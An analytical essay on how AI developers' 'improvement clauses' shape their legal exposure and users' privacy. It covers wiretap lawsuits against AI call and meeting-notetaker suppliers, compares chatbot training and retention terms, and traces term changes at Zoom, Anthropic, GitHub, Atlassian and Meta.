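*Ambriz v. Google* raised the same dispute over an AI product that Google sold to businesses. The product could answer customers' calls, or listen to them and suggest replies to a human agent. The plaintiffs had called companies such as Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, and said they had never agreed to let Google listen.

The same court dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 because Google had acted as Verizon's agent, according to Law360's *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*. The plaintiffs amended the complaint, and in February 2025 the court applied the capability test and let the case proceed. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reported that Google did not persuade the court with its argument that it did not train its models on the calls unless its business customers consented.

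Google's terms disclosed that it could use call data for its own purposes with the client's permission, and the court treated this as support for the claim, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Asking permission from Verizon, the client, protects Verizon but not the caller, whose consent CIPA also requires.

### How an improvement clause creates liability

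A supplier writes an improvement clause to show that it has its client's permission. But the person bringing the wiretap claim is the client's customer, who may never have seen the clause. That person's lawyer can cite the clause as the supplier's own statement that it has a separate use for the conversation.

In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in California to place an order and gave her address and card number to ConverseNow's voice assistant, thinking she was speaking to the restaurant. ConverseNow's website said that its "self-learning system evolves even faster every day", and its privacy policy reserved the right to use information to improve its products, services and advertisements. The court relied on both statements when it treated ConverseNow as a third party.

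The judge cited a similar ruling against Amazon Web Services, whose service terms let it use the content of calls to improve its machine learning. She also cited *Yockey v. Salesforce*, which comes closest to showing what difference such use makes to a claim. In 2023 the court accepted the capability test but found the plaintiffs had not shown that Salesforce could use customers' chats for anything except to serve its client. The plaintiffs added details about how Salesforce trained its AI models and improved its products, and in 2024 the claim survived.

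Deleting the clause is not a complete defence. In *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc* (Breyer, 2025), the judge from *Javier* considered the same ActiveProspect software, this time with evidence. ActiveProspect's licence barred it from using the data for its own purposes. The judge called this irrelevant to whether the company was capable of doing so, since some employees could open clients' accounts for technical support. A technical barrier to using the data would therefore protect a supplier better than a contractual ban.

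ActiveProspect won anyway, because nobody had shown that it read the data in transit. Its software recorded keystrokes mechanically and made them readable only after storing them. This defence will help AI suppliers much less, because a voice assistant has to interpret a caller's words as they arrive. In *Ambriz*, the court found that real-time transcription and analysis were enough for the claim to proceed.

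A supplier that hides its use of data to avoid all this would conflict with other laws, including the disclosure duties in state privacy acts. It is safer to tell callers who is listening and whether the supplier will train on the call, and to get their agreement before the conversation starts. An announcement that the company may record the call probably doesn't do that.

### Rulings since *Ambriz*

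Courts have continued to disagree. In November 2025, a federal court in southern California adopted the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analyses customers' calls. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes the ruling and reports that most recent decisions favoured plaintiffs but that no clear rule had emerged. Farley and Saladrigas are lawyers at a firm that defends companies in such cases.

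The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, has been more sceptical. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, decided in July 2025, it ruled for a shoe retailer whose website used another company's chat software. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the supplier might have been able to read customers' messages, but there was no proof it had read them or tried to. The ruling concerns whether anyone read the messages, not whether the supplier was a third party, so it limits the capability test's practical effect without rejecting the test.

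The next month, in *Popa v. Microsoft*, the Ninth Circuit held that a visitor to a pet supplies website had not suffered the kind of concrete harm needed to sue in federal court over recording software. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that this ruling undercuts *Ambriz*. "Collapse" is too strong, because judges have since accepted that secretly listening to conversations can be a concrete injury. A call about a bank account or an illness is also much more private than clicks on a pet supplies website.

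Vague claims can still fail for lack of standing. In July 2026, a court dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a case about AI features in Gmail and other services, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Google's Gemini model had accessed, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026). The plaintiffs have amended their complaint.

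The suit against Otter.ai, whose software joins and transcribes online meetings, bears more directly on training. Justin Brewer, one of the plaintiffs, attended a Zoom meeting in February 2025 without knowing that Otter would store and use what he said, according to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*. Otter replied that it merely served the account holder who had invited its software.

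In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping claims against Otter proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models. Those allegations could satisfy even the stricter extension test. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

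The rulings in *Ambriz*, *Taylor* and the Otter case all came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and none found a supplier liable. The defendants won in *Torres* and *Gutierrez*, where judges examined evidence. An improvement clause can therefore get a supplier into an expensive lawsuit, but these rulings do not yet show that the supplier will lose.

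Federal wiretap law is more favorable to suppliers, because it generally requires only one party's consent and exempts some interceptions that communications providers carry out in the ordinary course of business. Farley and Saladrigas report that in January 2026 a federal court in Illinois used the ordinary-course exemption to dismiss a suit over RingCentral's AI telephone service for dental clinics. The court considered live transcription and analysis essential to the service the clinics had bought. It would be harder to describe training the supplier's next model as essential to that service.

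Plaintiffs' lawyers now look for these clauses. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes two suits filed in July. One concerns SoundHound AI, which answers phone calls for restaurants. Bleicher and Landis note that the plaintiff quotes the company's privacy policy to show that it uses conversations to improve its services. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* advises businesses to consider restricting how notetaking suppliers use identifiable meeting data, including for AI training.

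The other suit concerns Granola, a notetaker that captures sound directly from a user's computer, so other people in the meeting see no sign of it. Under some subscriptions, Granola allegedly trains on anonymised meeting data unless the customer opts out. Participants without an account have no opt-out setting.

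## How broadly do AI developers write their improvement clauses?

The largest AI developers reserve the right to train general models on almost anything a consumer types into a chatbot. Most let consumers opt out, with exceptions that can be hard to find. Developers usually don't train on a business customer's data unless the customer agrees.

### Six American developers in May 2025

King and colleagues studied the policies of six American companies as they stood in May 2025. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect the documents a new user would see. They coded the 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy act, and a second researcher reviewed each coder's work. They did not use language models for the coding because they doubted the results would be reliable.

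The evidence for their main finding, that all six companies train on chats by default, is weaker for Amazon than for the others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Their results table marks Amazon "Not Specified" for default training, although the text counts it with the other five. Counting it is reasonable because the notice mentions improving "AI models", but that one sentence is the only evidence. Anthropic asked users to opt in until September 2025, and the researchers added it to the list when it announced the change.

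The text and tables disagree on other points too. In the text, the researchers write that neither Google nor Meta offered a clear way to opt out, but a table lists Google as offering one. The text lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI as companies that may train on uploaded files, while the table lists Google and Meta. Some of these discrepancies may be slips, but they also suggest that the documents are ambiguous, since specialists who read them closely could not classify them consistently.

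Amazon, Meta and OpenAI could keep chats indefinitely. Google kept them for 18 months by default, and Anthropic for five years, or 30 days if users opted out of training. But all six developers, including Google and Anthropic, appeared to keep some chats with no fixed limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

The companies differed widely in how they treated teenagers. Anthropic did not accept users under 18. Microsoft accepted them but ruled out training on their chats if they were signed in, and Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no separate rule on training for this age group. King and colleagues infer from this that the three companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, which is plausible but not something the companies stated.

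Google, Meta and Microsoft also reserved the right to train on data from their other products, so they can use data from people who have never used a chatbot. Microsoft listed its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with its ads. Meta included posts, photos and captions but excluded private messages.

These clauses show only what the companies reserved the right to do. King and colleagues assume that a company that "may" train on chats does so, unless it rules the practice out. That is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but it leaves unknown how many chats a developer uses and what it removes first. Microsoft was the only company that described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training, though others may do so without mentioning it. Practice can also be worse than the wording suggests. The researchers cite news reports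 in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users.

### Length and vagueness

In a larger study, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how hard such policies are to read. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. For Google and Meta, they used the companies' AI documents instead of their general privacy policies, which cover too many other products.

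The average policy had 3,346 words, about 54% more than the average for ordinary websites and apps in 2019. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses the length of words and sentences to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The policies' median grade level reached 15.7 in 2025, roughly the end of a college degree, compared with 13.2 for general software in 2019.

They measured vagueness by the share of sentences that contained at least one word from a list of hedges, such as "might" or "sometimes". In AI policies, that share fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025, compared with 72% for general software in 2021. On this measure, AI policies are only slightly vaguer than others and are improving, but it misses the kind of vagueness that matters most in improvement clauses. "We use your content to improve our services" contains no hedge, yet it could describe anything from repairing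 a bug to training a general model.

Tao and colleagues also compared consecutive versions of each policy and found 3,463 edits to individual sentences. Most providers edited the section on data collection and use, where improvement clauses usually appear, more than any other. When the researchers compared the edits with a timeline of 18 events, product launches tended to coincide with new wording, while regulators' actions had a slower and narrower effect. OpenAI expanded its explanation of training a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's regulator went to court over Grok.

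The researchers present these as correlations. Companies revise their policies so often that some edits would fall near a launch by chance. Still, the pattern fits poorly with purpose limitation, which assumes that a firm decides its purposes before it collects the data.

Some companies also seem to borrow one another's clauses. xAI and Alibaba appear to have lightly adapted a passage from Anthropic on collecting feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one place, the main change was replacing "Claude" with "Grok". A user who dislikes one developer's clause may therefore find much the same one elsewhere.

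### Improvement clauses as consumer contracts

European consumer law offers another way to judge these clauses. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as they appeared to EU consumers on November 6, 2025. Two people answered the same 59 questions about each service, and a team member experienced with legal terms helped them resolve their differences.

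Five of the six companies stated in their terms that they train on users' conversations unless the user opts out. Google did not, because it covers training in a separate privacy policy. The other five companies' terms let them train on the chatbot's answers as well as the user's messages. In the chat about headaches, those answers might include possible diagnoses that the user never mentioned.

The companies give users much less freedom. All except DeepSeek forbid users to train models on the chatbot's answers, and all six make users liable both for what they type and for what the chatbot produces. Developers have a reason for the training ban, because a rival could use the answers to build a cheap copy of their model, but Pandit and colleagues point out that the ban also applies to hobbyists.

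They argue that such terms may be unfair under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, which treats a standard term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Their argument is stronger against the liability terms than against the improvement clause, because users can opt out of training. But it would still give consumer authorities a way to challenge an improvement clause without first deciding whether the developer's legitimate interests outweigh the user's rights.

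### What the clauses cover

The table compares what six developers reserve the right to do with consumers' data. The OpenAI entry is based on its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on August 24. Anthropic's clause comes from a privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and summarises them automatically. Microsoft's comes from a 2026 copy of its Copilot FAQ. The wording for Google, Meta and xAI dates from 2025 or earlier and is taken from King and colleagues and from Mireshghallah and Li's *Position* (2025).

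| Developer | What it may improve | With which data | How long it keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its services and its models' "general capabilities and safety" | Prompts, files, images, audio, video and data from connected services | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Its models and services | Prompts, answers and coding sessions | Five years, or 30 days after an opt-out (2025 terms) |
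| Microsoft | Its generative AI models, for "you and others" | Copilot conversations, but not uploaded files | 18 months by default |
| Google | Its "products, services, and machine-learning technologies" | Gemini chats, files and voice recordings | 18 months by default, or three years if a person reviewed the chat |
| Meta | Its AI models and other products | Chats, public and shared posts, photos and captions, but not private messages | As long as Meta needs them |
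| xAI | Its Grok models | Posts on X, chats and voice inputs | No removal from a model once trained |

OpenAI is the most open about who benefits. It writes that it trains its models "for everyone", and it includes the interests of "broader society" in its legal basis. Its clause therefore covers "improve" in the widest sense, which includes training a general model that OpenAI can also sell to a bank. It lists many other kinds of data for improvement and research combined, including account details, device information and records of the ads that some users view. It notes that the data used depend on the activity, so not all of these necessarily go into a model.

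OpenAI gives Americans similar terms. The May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026) describes training on users' content as "subject to your control". OpenAI replaced that version on September 10, and ConductAtlas reports that users can still opt out.

Microsoft separates two kinds of improvement in its FAQ. It uses Copilot conversations to diagnose bugs, prevent abuse and "monitor, analyze, and improve performance", and presents this as part of providing the service. It lets users decide whether it may also use their conversations for personalisation or to train generative models. This is close to the separate controls that Christakis recommends, although "improve performance" is still a loose description of a use that users can't refuse.

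Microsoft promises not to train its Copilot models on uploaded files, whatever the user's settings, but this protection doesn't extend to conversations about those files, which it treats like any other conversation. If a user uploads a blood test and asks for a summary, Microsoft may still be able to train on the summary.

That FAQ covers the version of Copilot that Microsoft began replacing on August 18, 2026, and the new app has a separate page. According to ConductAtlas (2026), Microsoft also edited its general privacy statement in September, removing the sentence about training and opting out and referring readers to a "Transparency Note". Someone who reads only the privacy statement may now learn less, though the edit does not show that Microsoft's practice changed.

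The reach of a clause also depends on which companies can rely on it. OpenAI discloses personal data to its affiliates and lets them use it "in a manner consistent with this policy". An affiliate is any entity that controls OpenAI, that OpenAI controls or that has the same owner, so if OpenAI bought a maker of health apps, that company would become an affiliate without any change to the wording. Meta shares information with other Meta companies "to support innovation". Mireshghallah and Li report that in November 2024 X extended data sharing beyond its corporate group to "third-party collaborators".

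### What survives an opt-out

Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training. On X, users had to go through three menus to reach the opt-out for Grok. OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that it will not train on "new conversations" after a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about earlier ones.

Opting out does not always protect even new conversations, because rating an answer can override the setting. OpenAI writes in its Europe policy that it uses content to improve its models if training is enabled "or if you provide feedback". Suppose the user with the headaches has opted out, then clicks thumbs-down because the chatbot recommended a specialist they can't afford. OpenAI's help pages, as Mireshghallah and Li quoted them in 2025, allowed it to train on the entire conversation, including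 the symptoms. They add that choosing between two suggested answers could have a similar effect.

Pandit and colleagues found an exception of this kind only in Anthropic's terms. They examined documents that form part of the contract, and OpenAI states that its privacy policy is not part of its contract. A consumer who read everything they had agreed to could therefore have missed an exception in that policy.

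Developers have a reasonable case for keeping a conversation when the user rates an answer, because a thumbs-down is nearly useless to an engineer who can't see what the user disliked. But engineers can diagnose a bad answer without training on it or keeping it for long. In 2025 Anthropic could keep conversations with feedback for up to ten years, and Google for up to three, even if the user deleted their activity. Mireshghallah and Li call the practice deceptive. Whether it is deceptive depends largely on what users see when they click. A short notice beside the button, with an option to send only the rating, would answer much of the criticism.

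Another exception covers conversations flagged for safety review. The clause that ConductAtlas reproduces allows Anthropic to use them for model improvement, even if the user has opted out, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". The headache chat might qualify if the user asked how many painkillers would be dangerous and an automated classifier flagged the question.

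This exception has a better justification than the one for feedback. People who misuse a chatbot would have good reason to opt out, and the developer would then lose the examples it most needs to recognise misuse. But "AI safety research" could also include work on the general models Anthropic sells, although its help page from October 2025 gave the narrower example of training models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. Mireshghallah and Li also found the criteria for flagging conversations opaque, so users can't easily predict what will trigger a flag. Under the terms they read, Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

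It is less clear whether an opt-out from training covers de-identified data. OpenAI says it aggregates or de-identifies personal data and uses the result to analyse and improve its services and to conduct research. The statement does not make this use depend on the user's training setting. Read broadly, it would let OpenAI remove a user's name from a chat and train on the rest after an opt-out. It is more natural to read the opt-out as covering such chats too, because OpenAI specifically promises not to train on new conversations after an opt-out, and a specific promise should normally prevail over a general statement. OpenAI could remove the doubt by confirming this reading.

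De-identification can exempt a chat from deletion. OpenAI normally removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, but not if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account while the user allowed training. Someone who opts out and deletes everything today may therefore leave behind de-identified copies of last year's chats. OpenAI promises not to re-identify these chats unless the law requires it, though free text is hard to de-identify fully.

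### Why business customers get a different default

OpenAI reverses the default for organisations. It trains on inputs and outputs from its business versions of ChatGPT, or from the API that other companies use to build on its models, only if the customer opts in. OpenAI says API customers can opt in by giving feedback in its Playground, a tool for testing models. The change Anthropic made for consumers in 2025 likewise did not apply to its commercial customers.

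Whether Microsoft uses people's data for training depends partly on the product. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reaffirms Privacy Commitments as AI and Data Concerns Grow*, Microsoft does not train foundation models on organisations' prompts, responses or data in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and it makes a similar promise to home users of its Microsoft 365 apps. So if someone asked the same question about a letter in Word and in the separate Copilot app, only the conversation in the Copilot app might be available for training.

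Payment alone does not explain the difference, since Pandit and colleagues found that consumers who pay for a subscription have to opt out of training just as free users do. They accept that training might be a fair exchange for a free service but argue that it is no longer fair once the consumer pays. A developer could answer that the subscription would cost more without the data. If so, the developer could offer both prices and let the customer choose.

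The law explains only part of the difference. The GDPR discourages suppliers from training on clients' data, but developers generally exclude American business customers' data from training too, even though California's regulations allow a good deal of such training. Commercial pressure probably matters more. Companies worry about their trade secrets. Tao and colleagues recount that Samsung restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT after some of its confidential code leaked. Unlike a single consumer, a large customer also has lawyers who read the terms, and it can take thousands of subscriptions to a competitor.

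King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tiered system in which businesses have more privacy than the public. This system also bears on whether training on consumers' chats is "necessary", as both European law and several American statutes require. Developers can evidently serve and improve products for business customers without ever training on those customers' conversations. They may still need data from some consumers, because the business versions may benefit from what the models learned from it. But the business versions make it harder to argue that a developer must train on a particular person's chats for the chatbot to work for that person.

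Whether information is protected from training depends on the account it is entered into, not on the information itself. A clinic may pay for a business version of ChatGPT that excludes training, but a receptionist who finds it slow might paste a patient's letter into a personal account. OpenAI's consumer terms then apply to the letter, and only the receptionist can opt out of training.

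## What happens when a firm widens its terms?

A firm can rewrite its own improvement clause, often for people who already depend on the product. Five companies have tried this since 2023: Zoom, Anthropic, GitHub, Atlassian and Meta. Zoom runs video calls, and Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude. Microsoft's GitHub stores software code and sells Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which offices use to track work and keep shared documents. Meta tried to change the terms for businesses that use Facebook, Instagram and its other platforms.

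Zoom and Meta backed down. The other three changes appear to have stood.

| | Zoom, 2023 | Anthropic, August 2025 | GitHub Copilot, April 2026 | Atlassian, August 2026 | Meta, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | No express right to train AI | Training only on the chats of users who opted in | No training on any plan's data | Data improved only the customer's own service | Use of content that businesses put on Meta's platforms |
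| New rule | Broad licence over customers' content, including for AI | Training on consumers' new and resumed chats | Training on prompts, suggestions and nearby code | Data improve products for all customers | Crawling of businesses' own websites to improve and train Meta's products |
| Default | On | On | On | On, except for written content on the top two plans | On |
| Who could refuse | Nobody, under the licence itself | Every consumer | Every individual subscriber | Depends on the plan and the type of data | Nobody, short of leaving |
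| Notice | Changed in March, widely noticed in August | Six weeks | 30 days | More than three months | Two weeks from the first press report |
| Reaction | Outcry online | Criticism of the default | At least one university restricted personal plans | No known legal challenge | Protests, two injunctions and a competition investigation |
| Outcome | Reversed within days of the outcry | Stood | No sign of withdrawal | No sign of withdrawal | Paused indefinitely |

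Zoom's reversal was the quickest. Its new terms of March 2023 let it use customers' content for machine learning and AI, among other purposes. Few people noticed until critics spread the wording online in August. Zoom first promised not to train on audio, video or chats without consent, and within a week it promised not to train on them at all, though no court or regulator had ordered it to.

### Anthropic's choice screen

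Anthropic used to train on a consumer's chats only if the consumer had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. On August 28, 2025, the company announced that it would give consumers "the choice to allow their data to be used".

Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window about updated terms. The window had a prominent "Accept" button and, in smaller type, a switch that let Anthropic train on the user's chats and coding sessions. The switch was on by default, so anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing it allowed training. New users set their preference when they signed up, and everyone could change it later in the settings.

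Users could put off the decision until September 28, a deadline Anthropic later moved to October 8. After that, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

The law firm Goldfarb described the same screen differently. Its *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told clients that Anthropic could now use their data "by default" and that users who objected "must actively opt out".

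Both descriptions are accurate. Anthropic put the question to every existing user, which is much better than changing a privacy policy and waiting for somebody to notice. But it also chose the answer for everyone who clicked through without reading. To learn what users preferred, it could have shown two equal buttons with neither selected, though it would presumably have collected fewer chats that way.

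The difference has legal consequences in Europe, where a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, so Anthropic would need another legal basis. Wheeler reports that the new policy claimed a legitimate interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". That wording is hard to reconcile with the European Data Protection Board's view that a firm must describe its interest clearly and precisely.

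The same switch controlled how long Anthropic kept users' chats. The company kept its existing 30-day period for users who refused training, but extended it to five years for those who allowed it. Users could not allow training and keep the shorter period.

The change covered only new or resumed chats, a sensible precaution given that the FTC had warned companies about retroactive changes to their terms. But if the user with the headaches had described the symptoms in the spring and returned to the same conversation in November to say the headaches were back, the new terms would apply to that conversation, and the spring messages could go into the training data along with the new one. Deleting the conversation would keep it out of future training.

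Anthropic left its commercial, government and education customers under their old terms.

### Private code "at rest" and in use

GitHub had previously said it did not train on data from any Copilot plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026), a software developer's account of the policy change. On March 25, 2026, the company announced that from April 24 it would train on data from the Free plan and the paid individual plans, Pro and Pro+, unless users opted out. The Business and Enterprise plans remained excluded.

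Many programmers keep their code in private repositories, which only they and people they invite can open. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub promised not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage, but made no such promise about code in use. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, wrote in a separate post that the company used the phrase "deliberately", because Copilot has to process private code while someone is working on it.

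Suppose two founders keep the code for a headache diary app in a private GitHub repository. When one of them edits a file with Copilot running, Copilot receives the code around the cursor, the comments, the file names and the structure of the repository. GitHub may use this "interaction data" for training, though it will not copy the stored files into its training data. Over a few months of ordinary work, the founders could still expose much of the app through Copilot.

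GitHub disclosed this limit in its announcement. Still, a promise about stored code gives the least protection to the code people work on most. The setting applies to each subscriber rather than each repository, so if two founders share a repository and only one opts out, GitHub could apparently still train on the shared code through the other's account. The company does exclude repositories that belong to enterprises.

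Two details favoured users. Some subscribers had earlier refused to let GitHub collect this data for "product improvements", and GitHub treated that refusal as covering AI training too. Firms seldom give "improvement" its widest meaning when that favours users. GitHub also extended its licence to affiliates, including Microsoft, but promised that a user's opt-out would apply to them as well. An opt-out stops further collection but does not affect data GitHub has already gathered.

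Rodriguez gave some evidence, though no figures, that the data help. GitHub had begun training on Microsoft employees' interactions during the previous year, and programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. This supports the claim that training on real use improves the product, but it also shows that GitHub could get such data without relying on customers. GitHub said it wanted customers' data as well because customers do more varied work than Microsoft's staff.

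He also defended the change as consistent with "established industry practices". Anthropic had made a similar switch seven months earlier. Under Singapore's guidelines, such precedents can help a developer justify its own switch.

An individual programmer can respond only by turning off training, but an organisation can control what its staff use. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use Copilot on the university's code only through Business or Enterprise licences. Anyone who wants to use a personal plan must first turn off training and get written approval.

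### Atlassian's price for refusing

Atlassian had used each customer's data to improve that customer's service. It might, for example, analyse a company's documents to give that company better search results. From August 17, 2026, it would also use the data to improve its products for everyone. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* divide the data into two kinds.

"In-app data" are what people write, such as the text of a Confluence page or the comments on a task in Jira. "Metadata" are facts and patterns that Atlassian derives from that material. They include the complexity of a page, but also common phrases from searches and conversations with Rovo, the company's chatbot. The company gives "vacation policy" as an example, and leaves out rare phrases that might be unique to a single customer.

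What a customer could refuse depended on its subscription.

| Highest plan | Metadata | In-app data |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | On, with no way to refuse | On, but the customer can refuse |
| Premium | On, with no way to refuse | Off unless the customer agrees |
| Enterprise | On, but the customer can refuse | Off unless the customer agrees |

Only Enterprise customers could refuse all data collection. If a customer moved down from Enterprise, metadata collection would resume after 30 days' notice. Each organisation's administrator made the choice, so employees who wrote pages had no say, nor did clients whose complaints had been copied into those pages.

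Atlassian removes names and email addresses and combines data from many customers before using either kind. These steps should be enough for a count of a team's open tasks. They protect written pages less well because free text is hard to de-identify, yet Atlassian collects these pages by default from customers on its cheapest plans.

Atlassian excluded government bodies, customers with HIPAA compliance and some financial firms. It did not exclude schools and universities, even those run by a government. A school that keeps pupils' records in Confluence would have to check whether FERPA, the federal law on education records, allows Atlassian to use the data. European customers have a similar difficulty. France's regulator expects a client to authorise its supplier's reuse of data, but Standard customers can't turn off Atlassian's use of their metadata, so they have little choice. Atlassian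 would answer that the metadata are no longer personal by the time it uses them.

Atlassian offered customers who opt out later more than the other four companies did. It promises to remove their in-app data from its improvement datasets within 30 days and their metadata within 90, and to retrain any models it had trained on either. Retraining would be very expensive for a developer of large general models, but it is evidently feasible for the smaller models that rank search results.

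### Meta's crawling clause

Every business with an account on Meta's platforms accepts its *Commercial Terms*. These had covered only content that the business shared, posted or uploaded there. The new version, due to take effect on October 30, 2026, would have extended them to the business's own website.

*Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) prints the clause in full. Under it, a business authorised Meta to send automated software to websites "associated with" the business's products or services and to collect "any content available through them". Meta could use that content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" its products. The only way to refuse was to stop using Meta's business products.

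Rijo points out that the terms did not define "associated with". For a shoe shop, the phrase might mean the pages that list shoes, but a newspaper's product is its journalism, so the phrase could cover the whole site. The clause also covered pages that became available through other people's use of Meta's platforms, and Rijo notes that it did not explain how a business could give permission for a website it doesn't run. Another phrase let Meta create "test credentials", which suggests that its software could have logged in as a customer. That would be useful for checking a shop's prices, but also for getting past a newspaper's paywall, which was one of the things Norwegian publishers feared.

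Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported on the clause on October 15 after asking three legal experts to review it. *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026) quotes the passage with their conclusion that Meta could use the terms to argue that it was allowed to scrape news sites and train AI on the results. Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026) relays a related warning from legal experts that the clause could undermine publishers' licensing deals with AI companies. A developer has little reason to pay for articles if the publisher has already allowed their free use in order to keep its Facebook page.

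Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called reports that the terms would allow it to scrape news sites "false". He wrote that the update was meant to get "accurate information about products for sale on third-party websites" for use in advertisements and recommendations. This is a believable account of why Meta wanted the clause, but it doesn't address the experts' point about what the wording permitted. Meta could have limited the clause to prices and product descriptions.

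Stone also said that Meta's use of crawlers was not changing, and this has some support, since Meta's existing advertising terms already allow some crawling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), Meta described the new clause as consolidating terms for its advertising and business products. But Rijo found no similar clause in the previous *Commercial Terms*, from March 2024. Moving a permission from the advertising terms into the *Commercial Terms* would have extended it from advertisers to every business account, including that of a local paper that had never bought an advertisement.

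Heer suggests that Meta may have wanted a contractual licence as a second defence against copyright claims, a motive Meta did not mention. American courts have reached mixed results on the first defence, that training on copyrighted work is fair use and needs no permission. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, went further and argued that by asking for permission Meta implicitly acknowledged needing it. That doesn't follow, since companies often ask for rights they believe they already have to avoid a dispute later, which does help explain why a company might want the word "train" in a clause about product listings.

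The clause mostly concerned articles and shop pages, but websites also hold personal data. A clinic with a Facebook page might run a forum where patients discuss their headaches. The clinic could accept Meta's terms for itself, but it could not license what its patients had written about their health.

### Meta deletes "train"

On October 16, the day after the report, Meta deleted the word "train" from the clause but kept the other verbs. Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* that Meta also limited the uses to "advertising and business products".

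The deletion changed less than it seemed to. Companies train models to develop or improve products, so the words "develop" and "improve" can still cover training, as they do in the broad reading of Virginia's exemption. A publisher could answer that Meta took the word out under protest and so can't claim that the remaining words mean the same thing. That argument is reasonable, but the publisher would have to make it in court, after Meta had already crawled its site.

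The limit on products mattered more because, on its face, it stopped Meta from using the content for a general chatbot. But Meta's business products include generative AI that writes and designs advertisements, and Meta was also updating its *Ad Creative Generative AI Terms* at the time. It could have trained that system on a newspaper's articles without breaching the revised clause.

The experts Nieman Lab consulted were not satisfied either. In *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, Heer (2026) quotes them as saying that the revision still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt, the file that lists which pages on a website crawlers should not visit. Many publishers use robots.txt to keep AI companies out, but compliance is voluntary, and Meta could have argued that the publisher had agreed by contract to allow scraping.

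The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents American publishers, had called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". On October 23 Meta postponed them to November 20. In its account of the case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) links the delay to its contact with Meta. On October 28 Stone promised a full consultation with industry groups, which might delay the terms further.

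### The injunctions and the British investigation

Also on October 28, the Oslo District Court temporarily suspended the new terms. EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) reports that ten media companies brought the case and that the suspension lasts until a final ruling. An Associated Press article republished by The Free Speech Center, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), gives the number of companies as 180, probably because the ten are groups that own many newspapers or because others supported the case.

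Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, chair of the publishers' association, said the court had agreed that Meta holds a dominant position and that the terms were unreasonable. This is the winning side's summary of an interim decision, but it indicates that the argument rested on competition law, which bars a dominant company from imposing unfair terms on customers who can't go elsewhere.

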